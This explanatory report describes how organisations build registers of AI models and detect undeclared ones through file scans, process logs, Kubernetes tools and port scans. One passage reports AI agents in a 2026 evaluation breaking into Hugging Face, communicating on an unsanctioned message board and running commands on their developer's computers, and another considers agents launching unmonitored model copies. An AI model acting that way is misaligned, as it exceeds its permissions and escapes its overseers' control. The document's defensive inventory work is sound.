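# How organisations inventory and detect the AI models running on their infrastructure

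## What counts as a running model and why organisations count them

An AI model inventory is an organisation's record of the AI models it runs or uses, including what each one is, where it runs and who is responsible for it. Organisations keep one for much the same reasons they keep lists of servers or software. They cannot secure, pay for or switch off a model they do not know they have. The core of the inventory is a register of approved models and where each one runs. Organisations also search for models missing from the register, because models have become easy to start. Anyone with a decent laptop can download a small one and ask it questions within minutes, and an employee with access to a cloud account can rent far larger ones.

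The most pressing reason to count running models is that, if something goes wrong, a team that first has to find out what is running will take longer to stop it. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises customers to catalogue an AI system's roles, service accounts and API keys (the passwords that programs use) before any incident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards, signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity agencies, likewise lists asset inventories among the preparations for incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions.

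All this sounds clerical until someone asks what one model is.

### From one file to forty agents

An insurance company might download an open model, meaning one whose developer lets anyone have the weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, stored in one or more files. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes. The weights do nothing while stored on a disk, but anyone who has them can run the model.

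To use the model, the insurer's engineers start serving software, a program such as vLLM, Triton or Ollama that loads the weights into the memory of one or more graphics processors (GPUs) and waits for requests. Each loaded copy is a model instance. One instance can handle only a limited amount of work at once, so the engineers start twelve. They also set up three endpoints, the network addresses at which other programs can query the model: one for claims staff, one for programmers and one for the team that prices health policies. Each endpoint has four instances, and routing software sends each request to one that is free. Forty agents use these endpoints. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and uses tools to act on its answers. One agent might read a claim, use the model to identify missing information, write to the customer and file the reply.

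So the company is running one model, or three, or twelve, or forty, and each figure is right for somebody.

| Unit | Count | Who needs the number |
|---|---|---|
| Weights file | 1 | Staff guarding against theft or checking the licence |
| Endpoint | 3 | Staff deciding who may query the model |
| Instance | 12 | Staff paying for GPUs, or trying to shut the model down |
| Agent | 40 | Staff who must answer for what the software did |

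The figures in the table are less certain than they look. A large model may be spread over eight GPUs and still be one instance, so counting busy GPUs overstates the number of instances. Many companies let software add and remove instances with demand, so there may be twelve at noon and two at midnight, and a count is of little use without a time attached. Fine-tuning, which is further training on the company's own data, produces new weights, and someone has to decide whether the insurer now has one model or two. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that a system in internal use can fork into several variants for different purposes, each of which then changes separately. Agents are the hardest to count. Under the definition used by NIST, NSA and CISA, one agent system may contain several sub-agents and the software that coordinates them, so the insurer's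 forty programs could be forty agents or a few hundred.

Suppose the insurer's lawyers use a model that an outside company hosts. The insurer has no weights, instances or GPUs on its premises, and the endpoint belongs to the provider. The insurer has only an API key, a record of outgoing network traffic and a bill. Searching every disk would not find the model, even though the lawyers' agents may be reading the company's most sensitive documents. Searching for keys and traffic could find it, but would miss a model on a machine with no network connection.

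### Five ways to be missing from the register

The most mundane case is the forgotten deployment. A team builds a trial chatbot, the trial ends, the only engineer who could explain it changes jobs, and the instance keeps running. Nobody has hidden it. The weights are still on the disk, the serving software still appears in the list of running programs, and the cloud bill still arrives every month. But the chatbot no longer receives requests, so monitoring requests alone will miss it.

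Other deployments are shadow AI, the usual name for AI tools or models that staff use without the organisation's approval or knowledge. A programmer who runs Ollama on a company laptop leaves a very large file in a personal folder and a record of the download. A manager who signs up with an outside provider leaves network traffic and perhaps an expense claim, but if the manager uses a private phone on a private connection, the company has nothing to inspect. Sometimes a model comes inside other software without anyone having chosen it. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft of guidance on AI and cybersecurity, warns that systems with embedded AI are not always easy to identify, especially when a third party supplied them.

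An intruder may run a model on the company's GPUs, or use stolen credentials to call models through its cloud account and leave it with the charges. This leaves plenty of traces, but they identify the wrong user. The cloud provider's audit log, which records who did what to which resource and when, lists the calls under the employee or service account whose key the intruder holds. Saul's advice helps here because staff who already know which program owns which key, and what that program normally does, can check the log against that knowledge.

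A false description is harder to catch than a missing entry. A service listed as an approved model may be running a different one, or a job recorded as video processing may be serving a language model. The number of entries is still correct, and a search for unlisted services finds nothing. Detecting the error means comparing the file on record with the file on disk, the stated job with the computing power it uses, and the answers the approved model would give with those the service returns. An entry can also become false without anyone lying. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day through February. By March the assessment may no longer fit what is running. Their concern is legal disclosure, but a register entry goes out of date in the same way.

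Finally, a model may start another model. An agent with permission to launch jobs can launch more agents or a new instance, and an agent that obtained a copy of the weights could run it where nobody is monitoring. A model started this way would leave a running process, GPU use and log entries under the agent's own account, but no request from a person and no budget entry. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations that train or test highly capable agents to pay "particular attention" to channels for copying weights or running a model unmonitored.

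The closest public example of unlisted models dates from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the think tank CSIS, Mehta (2026) argues that the incident shows deep flaws in AI developers' security and in AI regulation. In "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", the independent evaluator METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI was running the evaluation itself, so the agents were not unlisted, and a perfect register would not have prevented the incident. But by OpenAI's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in "AI #195", five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, which is the sort of access a model would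 need to start another one.

These categories can overlap, since an intruder may find a forgotten chatbot before its owners do. They also differ in how much anyone is trying to conceal the model. A hidden deployment is a running model that someone, or another model, has taken steps to conceal. Forgotten models and most models that staff start for convenience are not hidden in this sense. A search that works well for finding these models may still miss many of those run by an intruder.

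### Recall and false alarms

Two figures describe how well a search works. Recall is the share of running models that a method finds. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags.

Say the insurer has 2,000 programs running on its computers. Fifty are model instances, and the other 1,950 are databases, web servers and the like. A scan flags 60 programs, of which 40 are model instances and 20 are not. Recall is 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. The false-alarm rate is 20 out of 1,950, or about 1 per cent. Even at that low rate, a third of the flags waste staff time, because other programs far outnumber models.

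The overall figure of 80 per cent can also hide poor detection of one kind of model. Suppose that 30 of the fifty models were forgotten, 15 were run by staff without approval and 5 were disguised, and that the scan found 29, 11 and none of them respectively. Overall recall is still 80 per cent, but recall for the disguised models is zero, and those may be the only ones the security team was worried about. Recall also depends on whether endpoints or instances are counted. A scan that finds one of the four instances behind an endpoint has found the endpoint but only a quarter of the instances.

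After the scan, the insurer knows that it flagged 60 programs and confirmed that 40 were models, but it does not know that 50 models were running. To calculate recall, someone must plant the models beforehand or count them separately. A published recall figure therefore applies to the models and machines in a particular test, and an organisation with different ones should expect a different result.

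### What official bodies ask for

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a voluntary guide with four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Govern 1.6, NIST wants organisations to have mechanisms "to inventory AI systems", with resources that match their risk priorities. The unit to be counted is therefore the AI system, which could be the insurer's whole installation or any one of its three services. NIST's companion Playbook, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-1.6*, is a little more concrete. It describes an organised database that may hold system documentation, incident response plans, data dictionaries, links to source code and the names of the people responsible. These are mostly documents about a system, so the number of copies and the machines they run on would have to go under "other information". NIST also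 matches Govern 1.6 to items in ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, that cover computing, data and tooling resources and so relate more closely to the machines. NIST is updating the framework and will revise the Playbook afterwards.

The draft Cybersecurity AI Profile, which adapts NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI, goes into more detail. In the row on inventories of software, services and systems, NIST writes that inventories should include AI models, APIs, keys, agents and data, with their integrations and permissions. An insurer that followed this would find the lawyers' outside model through its key. However, the draft has separate columns for securing an organisation's AI, using AI in cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI, and this list appears only in the column on defence. The column on securing AI says that standard cybersecurity practices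 apply and adds the warning about embedded AI. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) proposes replacing the statement about standard practices throughout the draft with one that no AI-specific considerations for the cybersecurity programme were identified. That would be odd in the inventory row, next to the warning about embedded AI.

There is still time to fix the inventory row. The preliminary draft drew more than 1,400 comments, and by April 2026 NIST preferred to drop its priority levels. NIST had planned a first full public draft for 2026, but in August the *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) was still describing advice for the next draft. The roadmap in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) includes another public workshop and possibly a second public draft before the final version. The project is now on NIST's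 *Cyber SI Profile* page, where "SI" stands for super intelligence. One recommendation in the working-session slides is to give AI systems unique and traceable identities and credentials. This would help organisations count agents whatever happens to the inventory row, because logs can't distinguish the insurer's forty agents if they all share one account.

Governments tend to count uses. Executive Order 13960, of December 2020, told US federal agencies to list their non-classified and non-sensitive uses of AI. The Government Accountability Office later found gaps in those lists. By that measure the insurer would have three entries, or one if it described the use broadly enough. Under Article 49 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system registers it in an EU database before putting it into service. Pricing health insurance for individuals is on the Act's high-risk list, but handling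 claims and writing software are not, so the insurer would register one of its three systems. Neither list would show the twelve instances, so an organisation could meet all these requirements and still be unable to tell its security team how many copies of the model to shut down.

### Models that never leave the company

Companies that develop the most capable models also use them in-house, often with fewer safeguards and wider access than any customer gets. Kwon and Casper examined how four sets of rules from 2025 treat this internal deployment and found three gaps. The four are the EU AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

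AI legislation differs in how far it covers models used only inside a company. The federal bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would not apply to a model that stays in-house. California and New York do cover internal use, and require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. The EU Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use. It exempts scientific research, but Kwon and Casper read that exemption narrowly, and on their reading speeding up commercial model development would not qualify.

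Another gap is that the rules are largely written for products that stay the same between assessments, whereas a company can change an internal model daily. California and New York require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but otherwise let developers decide which changes are big enough to disclose. The EU code ties reassessment to changes in capability, which suits a changing system better, but the provider still decides which changes are material.

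The gap most relevant to inventories is that regulators cannot independently establish that an internal model exists. When a company sells a model, users, researchers and competitors notice it, but an internal model attracts no such notice. Under the federal bill, officials could demand code, data and weights, but only from developers they already knew to ask. New York requires large developers to register, but registration does not show which models they run. Both state laws require summaries rather than the underlying evaluation data, and provide no way to check them. Kwon and Casper suggest, among other remedies, a trigger based on the total computing power a model has used to answer requests. This would be easier to verify than a company's description of its own system, though they concede that it might track risk poorly.

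They base their case on the text of the laws rather than on examples of developers who escaped oversight, but such examples would be hard to find if they are right. The security team in any large organisation has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it depends on what other departments choose to report.

Some of this has changed since January 2026. "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York has opened registration for large developers ahead of the law's start on January 1, 2027. "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

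## Building the register of approved models

Published guidance on register entries gives plenty of detail on describing a model but almost none on recording its running copies, so an organisation has to design that part of the entry itself.

### The G7 list

The description is usually an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM), a machine-readable list of the models, data and software that make up an AI system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) presents it as an extension of the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components inside a program. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, a company can save time by searching its SBOMs for the programs that contain it instead of writing to every supplier.

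An ordinary SBOM might not mention the model at all. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US agency CISA and 17 partner organisations, covers AI software but lets an SBOM leave out files that are not code. A supplier could take this as permission to leave out the weights, the file that matters most. For AI-specific fields, CISA refers readers to a list that the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published in May 2026. The French agency ANSSI's announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), describes the list as guidance on what organisations can reasonably expect an AI-BOM to contain.

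The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group sorts 50 elements into seven clusters. One cluster describes the document, including who wrote it, when, and with which tool. The other six cover the system as a whole and its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Of the thirteen elements in the models cluster, the four most useful for identifying a model are its identifier, version, hash value (a short code calculated from a file) and hash algorithm (the method of calculating that code).

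The agencies call these minimum elements, but none is mandatory. In CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*, Allan Friedman, who worked on SBOMs in several US government posts, objects that the document lists data that could be useful, and says a true minimum would look different. Dmitry Raidman, who has built an AI-BOM generator, thinks the list covers 80 to 90 per cent of what is necessary but does not deal adequately with runtime. Runtime matters most for an inventory of running models because it covers what happens once the software is running.

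Suppliers mostly write these lists in one of two file formats. SPDX grew out of efforts to track software licences, and CycloneDX came from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format, but Germany's cybersecurity agency requires at least CycloneDX 1.6 or SPDX 3.0.1 (BSI, 2025). The version matters because SPDX added dedicated sections for AI models and datasets only in 3.0. Otherwise the insurer can choose whichever format its security tools already read.

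### What a bill of materials leaves out

The insurer's AI-BOM would be the same whether the company was running twelve instances of its model, one or none. CISA tells authors to list instances of a component separately only if their descriptions differ, and the insurer's twelve copies are identical.

Three parts of the G7 list come closest to covering running copies. The entry on data flow can include endpoints, the infrastructure cluster can link to a list of hardware, and the performance cluster has room for uptime and load balancing. But a security team can't tell from an uptime figure which machine to disconnect. To find and stop a copy, the team needs to know the host (the machine), the process (the running program) and the account it runs under. It also needs a person to contact and a record of when each copy started and stopped.

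### One entry in full

This example uses the insurer's endpoint for claims staff. The model, Heron 70B, and its developer are invented. The first thirteen rows follow the G7's elements for models, and the insurer added the rest.

| Field | Entry | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Heron 70B | Developer |
| Identifier | pkg:huggingface/heron-labs/heron-70b | Developer |
| Version | 2.1 | Developer |
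| Timestamp | 3 August 2026 | Developer |
| Producer | Heron Labs | Developer |
| Description | General text model, weak at arithmetic, trained from scratch | Developer |
| Hash value | 7be2…90c4 (64 characters in full) | Insurer's software |
| Hash algorithm | SHA-256 | Insurer's software |
| Properties | 70 billion weights, two bytes each | Developer |
| Input and output | Text in, text out | Developer |
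| Training | Link to the developer's documentation | Developer |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Developer |
| External references | Model card, research paper | Developer |
| Approved use | Reading claims and asking customers for missing information | Claims team |
| Approval | 12 October 2026, expires 12 April 2027 | Risk team |
| Owner | Head of claims systems; deputy, claims platform lead | Claims team |
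| Endpoint | claims-model, internal network only | Insurer's software |
| Account | svc-claims-model | Insurer's software |
| Serving software | vLLM, with its version and hash | Insurer's software |

A second table lists the instances behind the endpoint. Each uses four GPUs.

| Instance | Host | Process | Started | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | node-07 | 48211 | 2 Nov, 08:14 | |
| B | node-07 | 48377 | 2 Nov, 08:15 | |
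| C | node-08 | 51902 | 2 Nov, 08:15 | 19 Nov, 02:40 |
| D | node-08 | 52066 | 2 Nov, 08:16 | |
| E | node-09 | 3318 | 19 Nov, 02:52 | |

Suppose the security team learns in December that an intruder controlled node-08 on 18 November. The table lists two instances to investigate, C and D. If the register listed only current instances, it would omit C, and nobody would look for C's logs.

Two of the other rows are included because deployments get forgotten. The owner is recorded as a job title with a deputy, so there is still someone to contact after an engineer leaves. The approval expires every six months, so someone has to check whether the claims team still uses the model.

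The entry for the lawyers' outside model would have gaps, because the insurer can't hash the model's weights or list the machines it runs on. CISA wants SBOM authors to say whether missing information is unknown or withheld. A register needs the same rule, because an empty field could also mean that nobody has checked.

### What a file hash proves

SHA-256, the algorithm in the example, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. It first pads the file to a whole number of 64-byte blocks and includes the original length in the padding. It then takes a fixed 256-bit starting value and mixes the first block into it through 64 rounds of shifting, adding and combining bits. This produces a new 256-bit value, and the algorithm mixes the second block into that, and so on. The value left after the last block is the hash. All of the roughly 2.2 billion blocks in the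 insurer's weights file affect its hash.

Running SHA-256 on the same file always gives the same hash, while even the smallest change to the file gives an unrelated one. For example, "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit in the usual text encoding, but their hashes begin 2cf24dba and 185f8db3 respectively. Two given files with different contents have about a 1 in 10<sup>77</sup> chance of sharing a hash by accident, so a match proves, for practical purposes, that the files are identical. Renaming or moving a file doesn't change its hash, so a scan can recognise approved weights under any file name.

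A mismatch proves much less, because staff change weights files for ordinary reasons. They may convert a file to the format their serving software needs, compress it by storing each weight in fewer bits, or fine-tune the model. Compressing the insurer's model from two bytes per weight to half a byte would shrink the file from 140 gigabytes to about 35. The model would probably answer most questions much as before, but its hash would be completely different. A hash check alone therefore can't distinguish a programmer's compressed copy of Heron 70B from a model the company has never heard of.

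The insurer should therefore record a hash for every version it approves and note which original it came from. It can record this lineage in the G7's description element. If nobody recorded a variant, the insurer needs a fingerprint that survives changes to the file to link it to its original.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group allows a hash to cover the weights, the model file "or other model related artifacts", so two suppliers could correctly publish different hashes for the same model. The register entry should state which file each hash covers, and a model that comes in several files needs a hash for each one.

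A hash in the register does not show which file is in memory, because an employee could enter the hash of the approved weights and then load different ones. The insurer's software therefore has to calculate the hash itself each time an instance starts, using the file that the serving software opens. Signatures on weights show who approved a file, but they also have to be checked at that moment.

### How complete are AI-BOMs?

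In the worked entry, most of the first thirteen rows come from the developer. An AI-BOM would be a convenient place to copy them from, and *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) measures how much information such a file would contain. The researchers started with 2.9 million public model records on Hugging Face, kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, and ran each one through OWASP's AI-BOM generator. The generator collects what it can from a model's public page and scores the result out of 100.

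| Category | Points available | Average share of fields filled |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% |

The generator multiplies the share of fields filled in each category by that category's points, adds the results and deducts a percentage if too many important fields are missing. The averages in the table come to about 57 points before deductions. The mean final score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7.

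The required fields were 100 per cent complete, but the generator can fill them in without knowing anything about the model. They are the name and version of the file format and the serial number and version of the document. Some of the zeros, on the other hand, may understate what developers wrote. None of the 97,940 files had an entry for intended use, even though describing intended use is one of the main purposes of a model card. It seems more likely that the generator missed this information than that every developer left it out. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's limitations may affect which fields appear.

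The score also counts a field as complete if it has anything in it. Almost every file had a description, but only 211 files (0.22 per cent) had one that went beyond placeholder text. The score does not measure whether an entry is true or a model is safe. The fields that Erfan and colleagues list do not include a hash of the weights. The sample excludes companies' private models, whose documentation could be better or worse.

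The counts for individual fields are more useful to the insurer than the overall score. Every file had a name, a version and an identifier. About 73 per cent had a licence, 39 per cent named datasets and 17 per cent described technical limitations. A generated AI-BOM would thus fill in the top of the insurer's entry, but someone would have to read the documentation to complete the rest. Someone would also have to check the model's identity, because many of the 269 top-scoring models were compressed or redistributed versions of well-known ones such as Llama and Qwen, and each version is a different file with a different hash.

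### When people fill in the register

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has spent several years checking registers that rely on people to declare what they use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered 23 agencies, and 20 of them reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Five of those 20 gave complete information for every use, while the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Two inventories included entries that the agencies later decided were not AI.

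The Small Business Administration (SBA) published no AI inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. In December 2024, the agency promised one by the end of the month on its web page *AI inventory* (2024), but the first did not appear until March 2026. It listed seven uses. GAO's audit that May, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reported that officials could not explain the missing years because the staff responsible had changed and the agency lacked documentation.

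The most detailed audit is of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, whose inventory grew from 10 AI uses in August 2022 to 126 active ones in June 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found at least one quality problem in each of 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly 10 per cent of entries did not say whether the AI was active or what stage it had reached. The IRS listed a tool for translating computer code and a chatbot for answering questions about code as one use because staff used them in the same work. GAO wanted separate entries because the tools run independently.

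Omissions are a more serious problem for anyone trying to find models. The IRS had left out the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, because officials did not know that ID.me was using it. The agency's criminal investigators had left out several contracted tools that gather online information for building cases. They said that the rules on commercial tools had been unclear, and that they might also have left tools out to avoid revealing sensitive information outside law enforcement. GAO suggested putting a brief entry in the main inventory and keeping the details in a separate, restricted one. The same arrangement would suit a company's security team, which may not want every employee to read a list of its tools.

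Staff cuts made matters worse. In early 2025 the IRS suspended its quality reviews, and by May it was accepting entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, because its officials preferred partial information to none. GAO suggested making key fields compulsory from the start, but the officials had a point. If the register is partly meant to help someone find and stop a model, an entry with an owner and a location is useful even without a description of the model's benefits. A long compulsory form also gives busy people a reason not to declare anything. The insurer could require the owner, the location and the approved use on the first day and ask for the rest within a month.

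People are more likely to keep a register up to date if it saves them work. Two IRS units separately built AI tools to find audit issues on the same tax form. Officials responsible for one tool told GAO they might have avoided some of the cost if they had known about the other.

### Declared and observed lists

Automatic collection avoids many of these problems because it does not depend on anyone having read the policy. It is also the only realistic way to maintain the table of instances. If the insurer runs twelve instances by day and two by night, the table gains ten stops and ten starts a day, or 7,300 entries a year. Software can record these along with the host, process, account and hash, and tools such as k8s-aibom already generate AI-BOMs from running clusters of machines.

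But software that monitors the insurer's machines cannot show who approved a model or for what purpose, and it would miss AI that runs on a contractor's computers, as ID.me's did. To find that AI, the insurer would have to read its contracts. IRS procurement officials warned GAO that keyword searches might miss some AI, since contracts tend to describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology. An official who had tried such searches still thought they were feasible. The IRS had contract-management software with an AI search function, which it had listed in its AI inventory, but as of May 2025 it had no plans to search its existing contracts for AI.

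Letting a scanner write whatever it finds straight into the register is a further danger, because a model that a programmer started without permission would get an entry and, a few months later, look like any other approved model. The insurer should keep a declared list, which people approve, and an observed list, which software writes, and investigate any differences. A running model with no approval may be shadow AI or the work of an intruder. If the software finds no running copy of an approved model, the project may have ended, or the copies may be on machines that the software does not monitor.

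## Finding undeclared models on machines, clusters and networks

The observed list can only contain what the insurer's software has searched for. A running model may leave a weights file on a disk, a program in memory, an open network port, a few lines of source code or traffic to an outside provider. Detecting each trace requires its own tool and permissions. The tools are decent at finding models that nobody has tried to hide, but most of them match names and settings, which the person who starts a model usually chooses.

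### Weights files

Weights files are a good place to start because they are large and mostly follow a few standard formats. The simplest search looks for file names ending in .gguf or .safetensors, two of the most common formats for open models. A better search opens each file and checks its structure. A GGUF file begins with the letters GGUF, followed by a version number, the number of weight tables and the number of descriptive entries. Those entries usually include the model's name and architecture. A safetensors file has no such signature, but its first eight bytes give the length of a header that lists every table of weights with its number format, dimensions and position in the file. A scanner can check that the header is readable and that the positions fit the file's length. A video or spreadsheet would almost never pass both checks by chance.

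Checking a file's structure takes a fraction of a second, while hashing all 140 gigabytes of Heron 70B takes minutes. The insurer can therefore check every file on a disk this way and hash only those that contain weights.

*AIROM* (2026), a small open-source scanner, works this way. It recognises GGUF, safetensors and six other formats from their first bytes and headers without loading the model, which is safer because some PyTorch files can run code when a program loads them. The scanner needs permission to read the files, and it can search folders, code repositories and saved container images. Its folder scan skips files listed in .gitignore, which programmers use to keep files out of version control. Model weights are often listed there because they are too big, so a scan could miss the files the insurer wants. *AIROM* can report what it skipped, and someone should check that report.

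Many companies also keep a central store from which their machines download software packages. JFrog's *Detect Shadow AI*, the instructions for one commercial product, describes a scanner that searches such a store and classifies the models it finds as managed, unmanaged or partially managed. The scanner covers only models stored as packages in repositories an administrator has selected. An empty results page may mean that there are no models or that nobody selected the right repositories, and JFrog tells customers who see one to check the settings. The scanner also misses weights that a programmer downloads straight to a laptop, because they never pass through the store.

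A file scan also misses disks it cannot read, such as encrypted drives and laptops that are switched off.

### Programs on staff computers

A security team has to look at processes to find out whether a model is running. *From Discovery to Defense*, by Splunk, which sells software for searching logs, gives ready-made searches for local models on Windows computers. The searches use event 4688, which Windows can write each time a program starts, and data from Sysmon, a free Microsoft monitoring tool. Sysmon can also record new files and DNS lookups, the requests a computer makes to turn a name such as huggingface.co into a network address. An administrator first has to turn on the 4688 events, separately turn on the recording of commands, install Sysmon on every computer and send all the records to one place.

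The broadest search flags a new program if its path contains "ollama", "gpt4all", "lmstudio", "koboldcpp" or a few similar words, or if the command that started it includes the name of a common AI library such as LangChain. Another search groups the results by user and login session, so the team knows whom to ask. Splunk also suggests checking for the folders these programs create, the ports they usually use and memory use of 8 to 32 gigabytes.

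Short names cause false matches. Jan is an app for running local models, so the search flags any path that contains "jan". At the insurer, it would flag every program that an employee with the username janet runs from a personal folder. The Sysmon version applies the same test to new files, and would label a spreadsheet called sales-jan.xlsx as "Jan AI" if Sysmon recorded its creation.

The Sysmon search can also miss models. It collects all new .gguf files, sorts them by product name and discards any it cannot match. If a programmer's browser saves heron-70b.gguf in the downloads folder, the search finds the file but discards it, because neither the browser nor the file has a product name on the list. The insurer could fix this by keeping the unmatched results. Splunk offers the searches as samples, so the insurer should adapt them.

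Even a perfect list of names would miss some forgotten models, because Event 4688 records programs only when they start. A chatbot that has been running for a year would not appear in a log that goes back three months, so the team also needs regular snapshots of everything that is running.

### Clusters and k8s-aibom

The insurer's approved instances run on a cluster, a group of machines that software called Kubernetes manages as one. Programs on the cluster run in containers. Each container starts from an image, a package that holds the program and the other software it needs.

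Google released k8s-aibom in July 2026 to find models on Kubernetes clusters. Messenger (2026), in *Securing the AI supply chain on GKE*, presents it as a way to resolve a common disagreement between security teams, who want monitoring software with deep access to every machine, and the engineers who run the cluster, who worry that such software will make the machines less stable. k8s-aibom runs as a single program with ordinary privileges, and developers do not have to change anything.

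It works in four steps.

1. It watches the cluster's records of workloads, including long-running services, one-off jobs and services set up through KServe, an add-on for serving models.
2. It compares each workload's image name, environment variables (settings passed to a program when it starts) and command with a set of patterns. The patterns cover serving software such as vLLM, Triton and Ollama, as well as agent frameworks, databases that feed documents to models, and training jobs.
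3. It writes the results as an AI-BOM in CycloneDX 1.6.
4. It attaches the AI-BOM to a record in the cluster and can send a copy elsewhere.

The same cluster state always produces exactly the same document, so an ordinary file comparison shows what has changed since yesterday.

One of Messenger's patterns, `^vllm/.*`, matches any image name that begins with "vllm/". Suppose the insurer keeps its own copy of the vLLM image, as many companies do. The copy's full name begins with the address of the insurer's image store, so this pattern would miss it unless k8s-aibom removed the address first, though the command might still reveal the model.

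Each finding gets one of three confidence levels.

| Level | What k8s-aibom found | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | The workload's settings name the model | vLLM started with `--model heron-labs/heron-70b` |
| Inferred | The image or settings match a pattern for AI software | An image whose name begins with "vllm/" |
| Unresolved | AI software is present, but its exact model, weights or version is unclear | Triton told to load whatever is in a shared folder |

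In a "declared" finding, the settings name the model, but the model may not be on the insurer's declared list of approved models. An unapproved model that a programmer starts in the usual way would still get the top confidence level. Messenger writes that a declared finding "represents clear human intent", but this is no longer a safe assumption, because an agent with permission to launch jobs can write the same command. Unresolved findings go to the security team for review, which seems right, but the team should also compare declared findings with the register.

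All this evidence comes from descriptions that somebody wrote when setting up the workload. If a command names Heron 70B but the file it loads contains another model, k8s-aibom would presumably report only Heron 70B. Google's storage option prevents a saved AI-BOM from being overwritten, so an intruder cannot quietly replace last month's record, but it also preserves any errors in that record. The tool covers only clusters where it is installed. Messenger gives no recall or false-alarm rate.

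### What answers on an open port

A port is a numbered channel on which a program accepts network connections. Ollama normally uses 11434, vLLM 8000 and LM Studio 1234. A scanner tries to connect to a port and reads any reply. Ollama answers a basic request with the words "Ollama is running", and two further requests return lists of its available models and those loaded in memory. The insurer can compare both lists with the register. The scanner needs a network route to the machine but no account on it.

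A network scan often can't reach the model server. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* explains that Ollama by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. A scan of the office network would therefore miss it on a programmer's laptop, and the insurer would need software on the laptop itself to make the request. Scanning only the usual port can also miss servers that do accept outside connections. *Ollama Drama* (2025), from Censys, a company that scans the whole internet, found more than a quarter of exposed Ollama servers on other ports. A scan that covered every port would have to try 65,535 of them on each machine.

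Some servers accept a connection but reveal very little. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) sent requests without a password to samples of exposed servers. Of 384 Ollama servers, 309 answered, compared with 10 of 362 vLLM servers. A method that relies on these answers would confirm most Ollama servers but hardly any vLLM servers, and vLLM is the software the insurer uses for its approved models.

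A machine can also reply convincingly without running a model. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes a honeypot, a decoy built to attract attackers, that imitates Ollama this way. It lists well-known models as available, does simple sums and waits almost a minute before answering when it pretends to load a new model. A scanner that counts replies would mistake it for a model server.

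Over 84 days, four of the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses, and 79 per cent of the requests were queries about the server's models or software version. Forty-five addresses sent 3,832 requests to download a model onto the server, including 501 for models altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. On a real server without a password, a successful download request would have put an unapproved model behind an endpoint that might well be in the register. Elzer and colleagues also logged 29 attempts to create a model under the name of an existing official one. The insurer should therefore list the models at every endpoint, including approved ones, and check that each model matches its name.

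### Counting exposed servers from outside

Several groups have counted the model servers that anyone on the internet can reach. For Ollama alone, the totals range from about 10,600 to 175,000.

| Ollama servers | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 155,423 | Search of an existing index, April 2025 | Hou and colleagues |
| 21,100 | One day, September 2025 | Censys |
| 10,600 | The same day, without suspected decoys | Censys |
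| 175,108 | All servers seen over 293 days | SentinelLABS |

Much of the difference comes from the length of time each count covered. In a joint project with the same scanning company, SentinelLABS counted every server that appeared at any point, and saw 36 per cent of them only once. About 23,000 servers that appeared persistently produced most of the activity, and that number is close to the one-day figure of 21,100. The larger total may also count some machines more than once, because more than half of the servers were on telecom networks of the kind that serve homes, where a computer's public address can change from week to week.

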